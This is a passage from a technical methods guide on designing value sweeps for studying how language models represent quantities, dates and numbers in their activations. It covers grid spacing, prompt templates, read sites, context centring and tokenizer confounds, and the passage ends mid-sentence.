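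A sweep of a cyclic variable should cover the whole cycle in even steps, including the stretch where the end meets the beginning, but count the meeting point only once. For example, midnight is both 00:00 and 24:00, so a grid with both would give midnight twice the weight of any other time. Modell and colleagues avoid this for dates by labelling them from 0 up to but not including 365.

Tiblias and colleagues describe labels that run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. Their circular distance treats 0 and 1 as the same point, so it places these two dates together. With 365 dates, the error is only about one day. If a researcher labelled months this way, December would have the same position as January. In a week that starts on Monday, Sunday would have the same position as Monday. The researcher can avoid this by counting positions from zero and dividing each by the number of values.

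Models' representations of ordinary numbers can have cyclic structure too. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that different families of models represent numbers with equivalent systems of waves. If one wave repeats every 10, a sweep of 10, 20, 30 and so on samples it at the same point each time and can't reveal it. A step of 9 is also misleading, because the same wave then appears to repeat only every 90. It is safest to include every whole number over part of the range, and irregular steps are the next best choice.

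### Boundaries and rare values

Some ranges cross a point where the meaning of the value changes. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and in many countries a person becomes a legal adult at 18. If the activations for 17 and 18 are further apart than those for other neighbouring ages, a sweep of every fifth age will spread this jump over five years. To see it, a researcher needs consecutive ages on both sides of 18, and a similar run of ages elsewhere for comparison.

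Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used this design to test the change from one digit to two. He ran every number from 4 to 20, with a control range of 11 to 19, and found extra distance at 10 but not at 15. He also ran 18 temperatures from −20 to 100 degrees Celsius and found no extra distance at the boundary between cold and hot, which he put at about 22 degrees. The temperature result is weaker because the values were about seven degrees apart on average and there is no exact point at which cold becomes hot, so the freezing point would be a sharper test.

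Rare values are another source of apparent structure. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a sample of web text, and their frequency fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. By that rule, 1 appears about 200 times as often as 1,000, and numbers up to 100 make up half of all mentions but only a tenth of the values in an evenly spaced grid. If the curve becomes irregular among the large numbers, they may have been too rare in training for the model to represent them well.

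Round numbers can help separate size from frequency, since 500 is almost the same size as 497 but much more common. Discarding values that a model handles badly, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did, produces cleaner data but may remove rare values. Researchers who do this should report which values they discarded.

### Choosing a grid and checking it

Extra prompts take little compute, so a researcher can usually sweep many values and choose among them later. Cacioli's whole study of number, time and distance took less than 30 minutes per model on one consumer graphics card.

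1. Choose one unit and a range in which the template still makes sense. For a quantity, the range should cover at least two powers of ten if the question is about compression.
2. Run every whole value in the range, or as many as the budget allows.
3. Set aside some values for later tests, such as every fifth value and one continuous stretch. All prompts with those values must stay out of the fitting.
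4. Choose the main grid from the rest. Use equal numbers of values per decade for a wide-ranging quantity, and equal steps for a cycle.
5. Add every available value around any boundary, and around a control point of similar size.
6. Compute the distances between neighbouring centroids, and add values where the gaps are largest.
7. Repeat the analysis on a second grid with different spacing, but keep a few landmark values, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, in both.

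Setting aside whole values matters because the same value usually appears in many prompts. Tiblias and colleagues used up to 500 activations for each task and split them into fitting and test data by example. With 500 activations and 38 durations, each duration would appear about 13 times on average, so nearly every duration in the test data would also be in the fitting data. A projection could then score well by learning a separate position for each duration, without learning how durations in general are arranged.

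The second grid shows which findings depend on the choice of values. In the made-up model, the number of components changes from two to three while the distances between the landmarks stay the same, so a researcher could confidently report the distances but not the number of components. Drawing several random grids of each type shows how much a result varies by chance. A difference between the types should be larger than that variation.

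Resampling the examples does not test whether a result depends on how the values are spaced. Tiblias and colleagues repeated their comparison on 500 random resamples of their data and found that the ranking of the shapes was stable. But every resample came from the same list of durations, so each had roughly the same logarithmic spacing. A second grid could use multiples of 40 days up to 1,440, all written in days. If the logarithmic line ranked first there too, the spacing of the original labels could not be the only reason for its success.

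## How should the prompt be built, and where should activations be read?

The same list of temperatures can give different shapes in activation space, depending on the sentence around each value and the token where the researcher records the activation. These two choices depend on each other, because the words after the value determine which later tokens are available to read and what the model has to predict at each one.

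Bhalla and colleagues always read activations at the last token of the prompt, after layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists five of their templates. In the last two, "day" and "year" stand for the value.

| Variable | Template | Prompts | Last token | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | "outside", the same in every prompt | Line |
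| Age | "They are {age} years old." | 99 | The full stop, the same in every prompt | Line |
| Colour | "The hex code {h_code} is for the color" | About 900 | "color", the same in every prompt | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Day | "It's {time} on day" | 420 | The name of the day | Circle |
| Year | "The date is year" | 199 | The year, or its last piece if it spans several tokens | Helix |

### Templates that end on a shared token

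The residual stream at each position starts from a fixed vector that the model stores for that token. In each of the first three templates, every prompt ends with the same token, so the last position always starts from the same vector. Any difference between 40 and 90 degrees must therefore have reached "outside" through attention, the operation that moves information from earlier positions to later ones. In the day and year templates, the starting vectors differ, so part of the weekday circle could come from the stored vectors for the seven names rather than from the model's processing of the sentence.

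The researchers read the temperature line at a shared token and the helix of years at the value itself, which makes the two shapes harder to compare. For a fair comparison, they could put the year inside a sentence, such as "In {year}, they moved house", and read the activations at the full stop.

A shared last token doesn't guarantee that the model carries much information about the value to that position. Only the temperature differs among the 150 weather prompts, so it accounts for all the variance at "outside", however small that variance is. The axes of a PCA plot are scaled to fit the points, so a weak signal can look as clear as a strong one. A researcher can check the signal's strength by comparing the distance between the coldest and hottest prompts with the distance between two different sentences about the same temperature.

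Another complication with the colour template is that the next word should be a colour name. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the model, they had to add ", which is" to the weather prompt to get a word such as "chilly", but they didn't have to add anything to the colour prompt. The model uses the activation at "color" to predict that name, so the bowl may partly show how the model arranges colour words. The same applies to their geography template, which gives a pair of coordinates and ends "are in the country of". The hierarchical tree they report for it could reflect how the model groups country names.

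### The value's token and the tokens after it

The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the number in the weather template can reflect only "Today it's 30", which could also begin a sentence about someone's birthday. A sweep read at that token would mostly show how the model represents numbers rather than temperatures. To read activations at the value's own token, the researcher should put the context first, as in "The temperature in Fahrenheit is 30".

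In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used templates that end with the word under study and a full stop, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving [word]." They read activations at the word, averaging over its tokens if there are several.

The value's token usually holds the strongest signal. Gupta and colleagues tracked the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on web text and found it was sharpest at the weekday's own token. At later tokens its radius shrank to about a tenth, and at most layers a classifier fitted separately at each position identified the day no better than chance. The temperature line can still be clear at "outside" because the weather template varies only the temperature. In ordinary text, the weekday is often irrelevant to what follows, and the later words differ between excerpts.

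The best layer also depends on the position. Gupta and colleagues read activations for the question "What day is two days after Monday?" at the word "Monday" and at the position just before the answer. At "Monday", they could recover the day perfectly from layer 2 onwards. Just before the answer, accuracy was 12% at layer 2, slightly below the 14% expected from guessing, and didn't exceed 80% until layer 18.

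Steering showed a similar shift from the value's token to the answer position. Changing the activation at "Monday" produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to 0% by layer 22. Changing the activation at the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. Activations read at the value's token in late layers can therefore show a clear shape that no longer affects the answer.

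Tiblias and colleagues recorded activations at three positions for each prompt: the last token of the time expression, the last token of the prompt and the answer. In the early layers, the structure was clearest at the time expression. It appeared at the other two positions in later layers, but the fit there was noticeably worse.

For times of day, Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the time expression and no clear shape at the later positions. Those prompts contain a second time, as in "It is now 19:37". They suggest that the two times may interfere with each other, or that the last token of this prompt may hold no relevant information. Either way, a sweep is easier to interpret if each prompt contains only one value of the variable. A single run computes the activations at every position and layer, so a researcher can record several read sites with little extra computation.

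### How the question changes the shape

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the task affects the shape. Their date prompts again describe three people's activities, and the model completes the last sentence with a name. One version ends "The first person that donated clothes was". Another uses the same kind of description but ends "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is". The researchers labelled each activation with the correct person's date or season.

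At the last token, the dates formed a circle when the question was about who came first, and clusters when it was about the season. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27 on the first task and separate clusters scored 0.46 (higher means a better match). On the season task, clusters scored 6.85 and the circle scored 6.52. The dates come before the question, so only activations at later tokens can reflect it.

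Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model reshapes the dates to suit the task. The season result is weak evidence for this, because the question names the season, such as "fall", immediately before the last token, and the correct person's date is always in that season. The activations could form four clusters because the prompts contain four different season words, even if the model ignored the dates. The labels also changed between the tasks, from 365 dates to four seasons, so the season test couldn't show whether the activations still preserved the order of dates within a season.

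A better test would end the prompt with a phrase such as "The season of Anna's birthday is", which requires the model to give the season when the prompt hasn't named it. The researcher could then use the full date as the label for both tasks.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, provide broader evidence that the task matters. They gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions and read activations at the last token of the prompt. For example, they asked for either the topic or the emotion of 1,920 short stories. In the later layers, the distances between stimuli matched an attribute's structure better when the instruction asked for that attribute than when it asked for the other one. The difference between instructions was small in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth.

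A researcher who wants the shape of temperature itself should therefore avoid templates that call for a particular kind of answer. Gupta and colleagues chose plain statements for their weekday templates partly for this reason. The seven weekday names received 74% of the next-token probability after the arithmetic question, compared with 2% at the end of the statements. A template that calls for a particular kind of answer is the right choice for studying how a model solves a task, but the resulting shape reflects the task as well as the variable.

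### Keeping only correct answers

A template with a question lets the researcher check whether the model understood the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, and required at least 500 of these for each model and task.

This filter can distort the shape found in the activations. A model is probably more likely to misjudge the season of 20 March than that of 1 May. Discarding the prompts it gets wrong would then thin out the dates near the boundaries between seasons, leaving gaps that make the clusters look more distinct.

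The filter also achieves little when the model does no better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 32% of the duration questions correctly and gemma-2-2b-it answered 26%, while picking one of the three names at random would give 33%. Many of the prompts that passed the filter must therefore have been answered correctly by luck. Both models still had well-defined shapes in their activations, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to represent the value.

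Labelling each prompt by its correct answer can make some values more common than others, even before filtering. If a researcher draws three dates at random from the year and labels the prompt with the earliest, half the labels will fall before about 16 March and fewer than 2% in the last three months. In the two full examples that Tiblias and colleagues print for this task, the three dates are within about a month of each other, which avoids most of the problem. A researcher should count the prompts for each value before and after filtering, and repeat the analysis with the wrong answers included.

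### One template or many

A single template keeps the wording and the position of the value fixed. But Bhalla and colleagues used one prompt for each temperature, so their data can't show how much of the line depends on that template.

Using many templates makes it possible to find out, as long as every value appears in every template, as in the 20 weekday sentences by Gupta and colleagues. Such sentences are harder to write when the values span a wide range. For example, "The soup is {f} degrees" works at 150 degrees but not at −10.

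Tiblias and colleagues instead drew names, actions and time expressions at random for each prompt. They measured how varied the prompts were with BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the vectors a language model gives their tokens. A score near 1 means the texts are nearly the same. Across 5,000 random pairs from each dataset, their prompts had mean scores of 0.80 to 0.85, while the weekday and month prompts from earlier work by Engels and colleagues scored about 0.96.

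A low BERTScore shows that the texts vary, but not that they vary in the same way for every value. Tiblias and colleagues excluded implausible combinations, so "once per year" never appears with an everyday action such as taking a shower. This makes the prompts more natural, but it also makes the action correlate with the frequency. Some of the difference between "daily" and "once per year" could then come from the difference between showers and rarer activities. Using only actions that are plausible at every frequency would remove this correlation, but it would also narrow the range of actions.

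Templates should also keep the value at a similar position in the text. When Gupta and colleagues varied the words before a weekday, they chose phrases with equal numbers of tokens, so the weekday stayed in the same position. Hu and colleagues balanced the positions of words in a set of Wikipedia excerpts and excluded words that began a sentence.

### Subtracting the context

Different sentences shift the activations, and these shifts can be large enough to hide the effect of the value. If every value appears in every context, a researcher can remove the shared part of each shift. Write the activation for value $v$ in context $c$ as

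$$x_{cv} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_v + \gamma_{cv}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_c$ is the shift that context $c$ gives to every value, $\beta_v$ is the average effect of value $v$, and $\gamma_{cv}$ is the interaction, the effect specific to that context and value together. The effects $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_v$ each average to zero, and $\gamma_{cv}$ averages to zero over the values in any one context and over the contexts for any one value. Without the interaction, the decomposition is Modell's sum of a concept's contribution and everything else.

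The average over all values in context $c$ is $\mu + \alpha_c$. Subtracting it leaves

$$x_{cv} - \bar{x}_c = \beta_v + \gamma_{cv}.$$

This step is within-context centring. It removes the topic, style and length of the sentence to the extent that they affect all values equally.

Gupta and colleagues tried it on natural text. They collected 49,678 web excerpts, each exactly 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the weekday circle at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first the days overlapped heavily. An activation was typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from the centre of its own weekday, while the centres of neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart.

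They then made six copies of each excerpt, each with a different one of the other six weekdays, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The typical distance fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. They did not rotate the activations to line them up, so the days must have kept nearly the same arrangement and orientation from one excerpt to the next.

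Squaring the two distances gives variances of about 0.42 and 0.05, so roughly seven-eighths of the variance within a weekday came from a shift that all seven days shared. If the design were not crossed and each weekday had its own unrelated excerpts, a researcher would need about eight times as many excerpts per day to locate the centroids relative to one another with the same precision.

Replacing the weekday also deals with a bias that adding more text cannot remove. Excerpts about church services are more likely to end in "Sunday" than in "Tuesday", so an ordinary average for Sunday would include some of the effect of church services. After the replacement, all seven days appear in the same excerpts. However, some of the new texts are odd, such as one that turns "Easter Sunday" into "Easter Wednesday".

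If every value appears once in every context, centring does not change the distances between centroids, because each centroid already includes the same set of context effects. It does change the scatter around the centroids and the results of any PCA on the individual activations. Without centring, the first components may reflect differences between the sentences instead of the variable.

### Measuring the interaction

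Centring leaves the interaction in place, so a researcher needs to know how large it is. With $\bar{x}_v$ as the mean for value $v$ over all contexts and $\bar{x}$ as the overall mean, it is

$$\gamma_{cv} = x_{cv} - \bar{x}_c - \bar{x}_v + \bar{x}.$$

A useful summary is the share of the variance that remains after centring and belongs to the interaction:

$$I = \frac{\sum_{c,v} \lVert \gamma_{cv} \rVert^2}{\sum_{c,v} \lVert x_{cv} - \bar{x}_c \rVert^2}.$$

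If $I$ is 0, every context gives exactly the same shape. A language model gives the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, apart from rounding, so all of $\gamma_{cv}$ comes from the combination of context and value. In an experiment with people, part of it would be random noise.

Suppose that three temperatures have positions 1, 2 and 3 along one direction in a weather forecast, and 5, 7 and 9 in a diary. After centring, the positions are −1, 0 and 1 in the forecast and −2, 0 and 2 in the diary. The averages are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, so each extreme value differs from its average by 0.5. The interaction therefore accounts for only 10% of the variance ($I = 1/10$), even though the distances in the diary are twice those in the forecast. A small $I$ can still allow a noticeable change in shape.

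In units of the squared radius, the variance between weekdays is about 1 and the remaining scatter is 0.05, so $I$ is about 5% in the plane where the weekday circle is clearest. The interaction could be larger in the other dimensions.

Hu and colleagues found a larger interaction for ordinary words. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral template and five others that brought out aspects such as a word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word moved from its neutral position. Across the models and layers they report, the words typically moved in directions 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction. If the effects of context and word were additive, every word would have moved by the same vector.

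Random directions in such a high-dimensional space would be about 90 degrees away, so the words do share a substantial part of their movement. More abstract words deviated further from the average direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations were modest, between −0.2 and −0.4 in the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details. The values of a single variable, such as temperatures, have more in common than 1,000 assorted words, so a sweep may have a smaller interaction, but the researcher should measure it.

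Cheng and Kriegeskorte's method shows what kind of interaction is present. They fit a rule that maps the activations under one instruction to those under another, and test it on held-out stimuli. The simplest rule is a shift, which is what the additive model predicts. Later rules also allow rotation and overall scaling, then separate scaling of each axis, then any linear mixing of the dimensions, and finally a nonlinear change. The gain in explained variance at each step shows how much the extra freedom helps.

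The shift explained the largest share of the change in activations, especially in the early layers, and the more complex rules contributed more in the middle and late layers. But a shift moves every point equally, so it can't change their shape. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the transformed ones, the distances between stimuli came close to those under the target instruction only if the rule allowed linear mixing. The additive model can therefore explain most of the change in activations but miss the change in geometry.

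Averaging over templates is risky when the interaction is large. Suppose temperature follows a half circle in every template, but each template's curve bends in a different direction, at right angles to all the others. Averaging over $n$ templates preserves the distance between the ends but divides the height of the bend by $\sqrt{n}$. With 20 templates, the height falls from 1 to 0.22, and the centroids look much straighter than the curve in any single template. Before averaging, researchers should plot the values separately for several templates. They can also check this numerically by fitting the shape to half of the templates and testing it on the other half.

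## How is the concept separated from its surface tokens?

Averaging over many templates cancels much of the effect of the surrounding sentence, but not the effect of how the value is written, because that is the same in every template. In a temperature sweep, the activations for 50 and 51 degrees may lie close together because the temperatures are similar or just because both numbers begin with a 5.

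A property of the wording or tokens that changes together with the concept is a surface confound. The table lists the common ones.

| Property | Example | Possible effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Shared digits | 50 and 51 share a digit, but 49 and 50 don't | Numbers with the same first digit form groups |
| Digit count | 99 has two digits and 100 has three | A jump at 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| Number of tokens | "10" is one token in Llama 3 and two in Qwen 2.5 | A jump wherever the count changes |
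| Frequency | 100 is more common in text than 101 | Common values stand apart from their neighbours |
| Word length | "May" has three letters and "September" has nine | Values with long names lie close together |
| Position in the prompt | A value with more tokens pushes later words further along | A shift at every later read site |

Digit count and frequency also vary with a number's size over a wide range, so they can produce a well-ordered curve by themselves, as the lengths of random letter strings did in the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues.

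### How tokenizers split numbers and dates

Model families tokenize numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among those that give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. Gemma 4 splits numbers into single digits, according to *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026).

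Cacioli reports that the number 10 is one token in Llama 3, two in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and three in Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which use a separate token for the preceding space. An extra gap between 9 and 10 in Qwen 2.5 could therefore come from the change in token count, but the same gap in Llama 3 could not, because both numbers are single tokens there.

A made-up model shows what splitting alone can do. Suppose the model stores one vector for each of the ten digits, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and a researcher averages the vectors over the tokens of each number. With $e_5$ as the vector for the digit 5, and so on, the positions of 50 and 51 are

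$$\frac{e_5 + e_0}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e_5 + e_1}{2},$$

which are 0.71 apart. The numbers 49 and 50 share no digit and are 1 apart. The step from 99 to 100 has a length of 1.25, and the next step, to 101, has a length of only 0.47. A plot would show 50 near 51 and a break at 100, yet nothing in this model represents size. It even puts 15 and 51 at the same point.

Reading only the last token gives a different pattern. In a model that splits numbers into single digits, 50, 60 and 70 all end in the token "0", so their last positions start from the same vector, while 50 and 51 start from different ones.

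If 50 and 51 are each a single token, they have no tokens in common, so any similarity between their representations must come from what the model learned in training. But each model has single tokens for only a limited range of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives this range as 0 to 361 for GPT-J, 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 for Llama-3.1-8B. A sweep of oven temperatures up to 450 degrees would exceed the range in GPT-J but not in the other two models.

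How a longer number is split into tokens also depends on the direction of grouping. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes left-to-right grouping from right-to-left grouping, which fits the way people carry digits in addition. Grouping in threes from the left splits 1998 into "199" and "8", so all the years of a decade share a first token. Grouping from the right splits it into "1" and "998", so 1000 to 1999 share a first token and both tokens change at 2000.

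Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so the last token of a four-digit year is a single digit. Bhalla and colleagues reported a helix of years using activations read at that token, in the prompt "The date is [year]". The token's embedding repeats every ten years. If the helix makes one turn per decade, the repeating embedding could account for the turning, and the model would need to add only a gradual change along the axis. Reading activations at a final token shared by all the prompts, such as a full stop, avoids this problem.

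Dates with a month name have a similar problem. Tiblias and colleagues wrote dates as "the 16th of January" and used the last token of the date, which is the month. All the dates in a month then start from the same vector, while consecutive dates in different months, such as 31 January and 1 February, start from different ones. If the twelve month vectors were arranged in a circle, that would be enough to produce a fairly good circular fit at that token. To test whether the model also arranges the days, a researcher can subtract each month's average and check whether the remaining differences follow the day of the month.

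Tokenization affects a model's outputs as well as its starting vectors. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that splitting integers and dates into arbitrary fragments can hide the place value of each digit. It also cites experiments in which regrouping the digits changed the accuracy of leading models and the kinds of errors they made.

### Do models represent digits as well as quantities?

Giving each number its own token doesn't remove the influence of its digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They chose this range because, they say, each number in it is a single token in all six models. That is doubtful for Mixtral, since Mistral 7B, from the same company, splits numbers into digits.

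They fitted the ratings with two distances. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace in order to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance is

$$d_{\log}(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|},$$

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. For 100 and 200, the edit distance is 1 and the numerical distance is 0.5.

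Averaged over the models, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Adding edit distance to numerical distance therefore raises the explained variance by about 12 percentage points. Either distance could account for roughly another 10 points, and the regression can't separate their contributions.

The context around each number changed how much edit distance added to numerical distance. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote each number inside `str()`, which marks text in some programming languages, edit distance added about 21 points. When they used `int()`, which marks a whole number, it added about 8.

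These ratings are model outputs, so Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model two numbers and read the activations at layer 25 at the end of the prompt. The predictions of a probe trained on numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. For a probe trained on edit distance, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.65. Even a perfect probe for numerical distance would correlate somewhat with edit distance, because pairs such as 7 and 700 are far apart on both measures.

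The digits also affected decisions. In one task, the models had to pick which of two test tubes, with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to 785. Across thousands of such questions, Llama-3.1-8B picked the option with more matching digits 37% of the time, and 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time with either length.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested whether a number's individual digits can be read from activations. They ran the numbers up to 2,000 through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained a separate probe for each digit position on 1,800 of them. Each probe maps an activation to a point on a circle, where the digit $t$ should be at the angle $2\pi t/10$. On the other 200 numbers, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral,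 averaged over layers 3 and above.

The same method in other number bases usually recovered no more than 20% of the numbers. This is strong evidence for base 10, because a probe for base 9 or 11 needs about the same precision as one for base 10. Levy and Geva also used a probe that put all 2,000 values on a single circle, and it found the right value less than 1% of the time. This result is weaker evidence against a representation of the whole value, because the probe must place each number within 0.09 degrees of its correct angle, while a digit probe can be off by almost 18 degrees.

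They then tested whether Llama uses these circles. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit of the first number to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An earlier method that shifts the whole value along a line was exactly right less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form.

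Kantamneni and Tegmark found both size and digit patterns in one structure. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear function of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A generalized helix represents a number with one term that grows with the number's size and others that repeat every $T$ numbers. On the circle for $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position because they end in the same digit.

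"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by running GPT-J on an addition problem and replacing the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. At the best layer, this raised GPT-J's score for the answer the new number would give by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the new number's real activation. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1, so a smooth function of the number's size was not enough. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the first few principal components, which suggests that it leaves out something those tasks need.

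Both studies also found a break at 100. In GPT-J, the first principal component for the numbers 0 to 360 jumps there, and in Llama 3, Levy and Geva's plot shows 0 to 99 on a separate arc. Since 99 and 100 are single tokens in both models, token count can't be the cause. Digit count is the obvious candidate, although numbers above 100 are also rarer and probably appear in different kinds of text.

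Whether a digit pattern is a confound depends on the question. In a study of addition, the last digit is part of what the model needs to compute. But if the concept is temperature, a loop in the activations that repeats every ten degrees is a confound, because it comes from how the numbers are written and not from warmth.

### Writing the same value in other ways

The simplest control is to replace digits with number words. "Fifty" and "fifty-one" don't share a digit as 50 and 51 do, and going from "ninety-nine" to "one hundred" doesn't add a digit as going from 99 to 100 does. If the curve for the words matches the curve for the digits, the digit tokens can't be the only source of its shape.

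But the words may still make the model represent digits. Levy and Geva trained probes on Llama 3 using only digits, then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes identified 69% of the numbers correctly. A bump that repeats every ten degrees could therefore remain after the change to words. English number words also share parts with each other, such as the "fifty" in every number from 50 to 59.

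Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found much weaker agreement between numbers written as digits and as words. They tested 24 embedding models, which turn each text into one vector and are trained to place similar texts close together. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one of the most downloaded, "nine liters" was dissimilar to every quantity written in digits, and even its match with "9 liters" was fairly weak.

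Shared characters seem to explain part of the problem. In several of the models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". For pairs of whole numbers, embedding similarity followed character similarity more closely than numerical similarity in at least 18 of the 24 models. Reweighting the dimensions with a linear probe helped only a little. These results show how strong the effect of spelling can be, but they come from short phrases and a special kind of model, so they aren't evidence of how a chat model represents a temperature in a sentence.

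Writing the numbers in a second language changes which values share a word. In French, 70 is "soixante-dix", literally "sixty-ten", so 70 to 79 share "soixante" with 60 to 69. If spelling causes the grouping in the activations, English should give separate groups for the sixties and seventies, and French one large group. German puts the units first, so 51 is "einundfünfzig", literally "one-and-fifty". These tests require number words, because all three languages write the digits the same way.

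Tiblias and colleagues cite several studies that found shared structure across languages in multilingual models. This makes a second language a promising control, though shared structure for words in general doesn't guarantee a shared curve for temperatures. The researcher also has to check that the model handles the second language well, because poor comprehension could flatten or distort the curve.

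Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the temperature that each number refers to. Suppose a Celsius sweep shows a bump every ten degrees. A Fahrenheit sweep will also show one every ten degrees if the bumps follow the digits, but every 18 degrees if they follow the temperature. Similarly, a break at 100 in Celsius should move to 212 in Fahrenheit if it is caused by the boiling point of water, but stay at 100 if it is caused by the third digit.

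The two curves may also be offset from each other, because the unit itself affects the activations. Fahrenheit, for instance, appears mostly in American texts, and Celsius in most others. Subtracting each unit's average, as with contexts, removes this offset if both sweeps cover the same temperatures.

Language models may not convert units reliably. Cacioli compared "120 seconds" with "2 minutes", and the results suggested that the wording mattered more than the amount. In the embedding models, Opitz and Michail found that no pair of units had the constant, near-perfect similarity that equal quantities should have. Among the pairs they plotted for two models, seconds and milliseconds in the Qwen model came closest, with a similarity of about 0.9. So if the curves for two units don't match, the researcher can't tell whether the original curve reflects the digits or the model fails to convert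 the units.

### References that contain no number

A prompt can also imply a value without stating it. In one set by Tiblias and colleagues, each prompt dates three people's births by historical events, with sentences such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope," and ends "The oldest is". The events come from a Wikipedia timeline of the 20th century, and the model must recall their dates from training.

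At the end of these prompts, a half circle fit the dates best in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a score of 2.07, compared with 1.91 for a straight line and 0.62 for separate clusters. It also ranked first in the two smaller models with complete results. Earlier studies had found a similar U shape for written years of the 20th century. This agreement suggests that the order of the years doesn't depend on their digits in the prompt, but the exact shape is uncertain because the half circle scored only slightly higher than the line.

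This control removes the digits of the year from the prompt, but the model may still recall the date in a form that contains digits. A sentence about a treaty or a ship also contains names and vocabulary from its period, so a model could place it in the right decade without recalling a date. Even the numeral in "Pius X" is a clue, because Pius X, XI and XII became pope in 1903, 1922 and 1939. A researcher can match the types of event across decades, for example by including the same number of elections and the same number of shipwrecks in each.

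Names of people, places and works have been used as prompts of this kind for longer. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used them and recovered locations and dates from the activations with linear probes. Modell similarly used titles of songs, films and books. Tiblias and colleagues applied the idea to cities, with prompts about who lives closest to whom that never mention latitude or longitude. A sphere fitted the activations best in all three models they tested. The wording can also hint at location here, because the spelling of "Heidelberg" or "Cancún" suggests a region.

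### The same number in another role

The opposite control keeps the number and changes what it means. "Bus number 30 stops outside" ends on the same word as the weather template but isn't about temperature. The researcher runs every number from the temperature sweep through the bus sentence and compares the two shapes. If the bus numbers form the same curve with the same spacing, the curve reflects numbers in general. A feature that appears only in the weather sentences, such as a bend near freezing, is better evidence for temperature.

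One set may be more spread out than the other. At the shared last word, a model might carry less information about the bus number because nothing later is likely to depend on it. The researcher should therefore compare distances both before and after scaling each set to the same overall size.

When a prompt adds words around a value, the control is a phrase of equal length with an unrelated meaning. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for earlier and later times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the previous or the next day. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed the whole shift to time of day.

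The number of tokens has to match in the model under study. A phrase containing "10" is one token longer in Qwen 2.5 than in Llama 3, if the other words split the same way.

### A crossed example with two units

One design can combine the change of unit and the change of role, for example by writing the numbers 30 and 86 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The prompts for 30°C and 86°F describe the same temperature with different digits. Those for 30°C and 30°F use the same digits for different temperatures, since 30°F is about −1°C. All four prompts can use a template such as "The metal plate is at 30°C."

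In the order 30°C, 86°F, 30°F, 86°C, the conceptual distances $M$ (in degrees Celsius) and the surface distances $S$ (in edited characters) are

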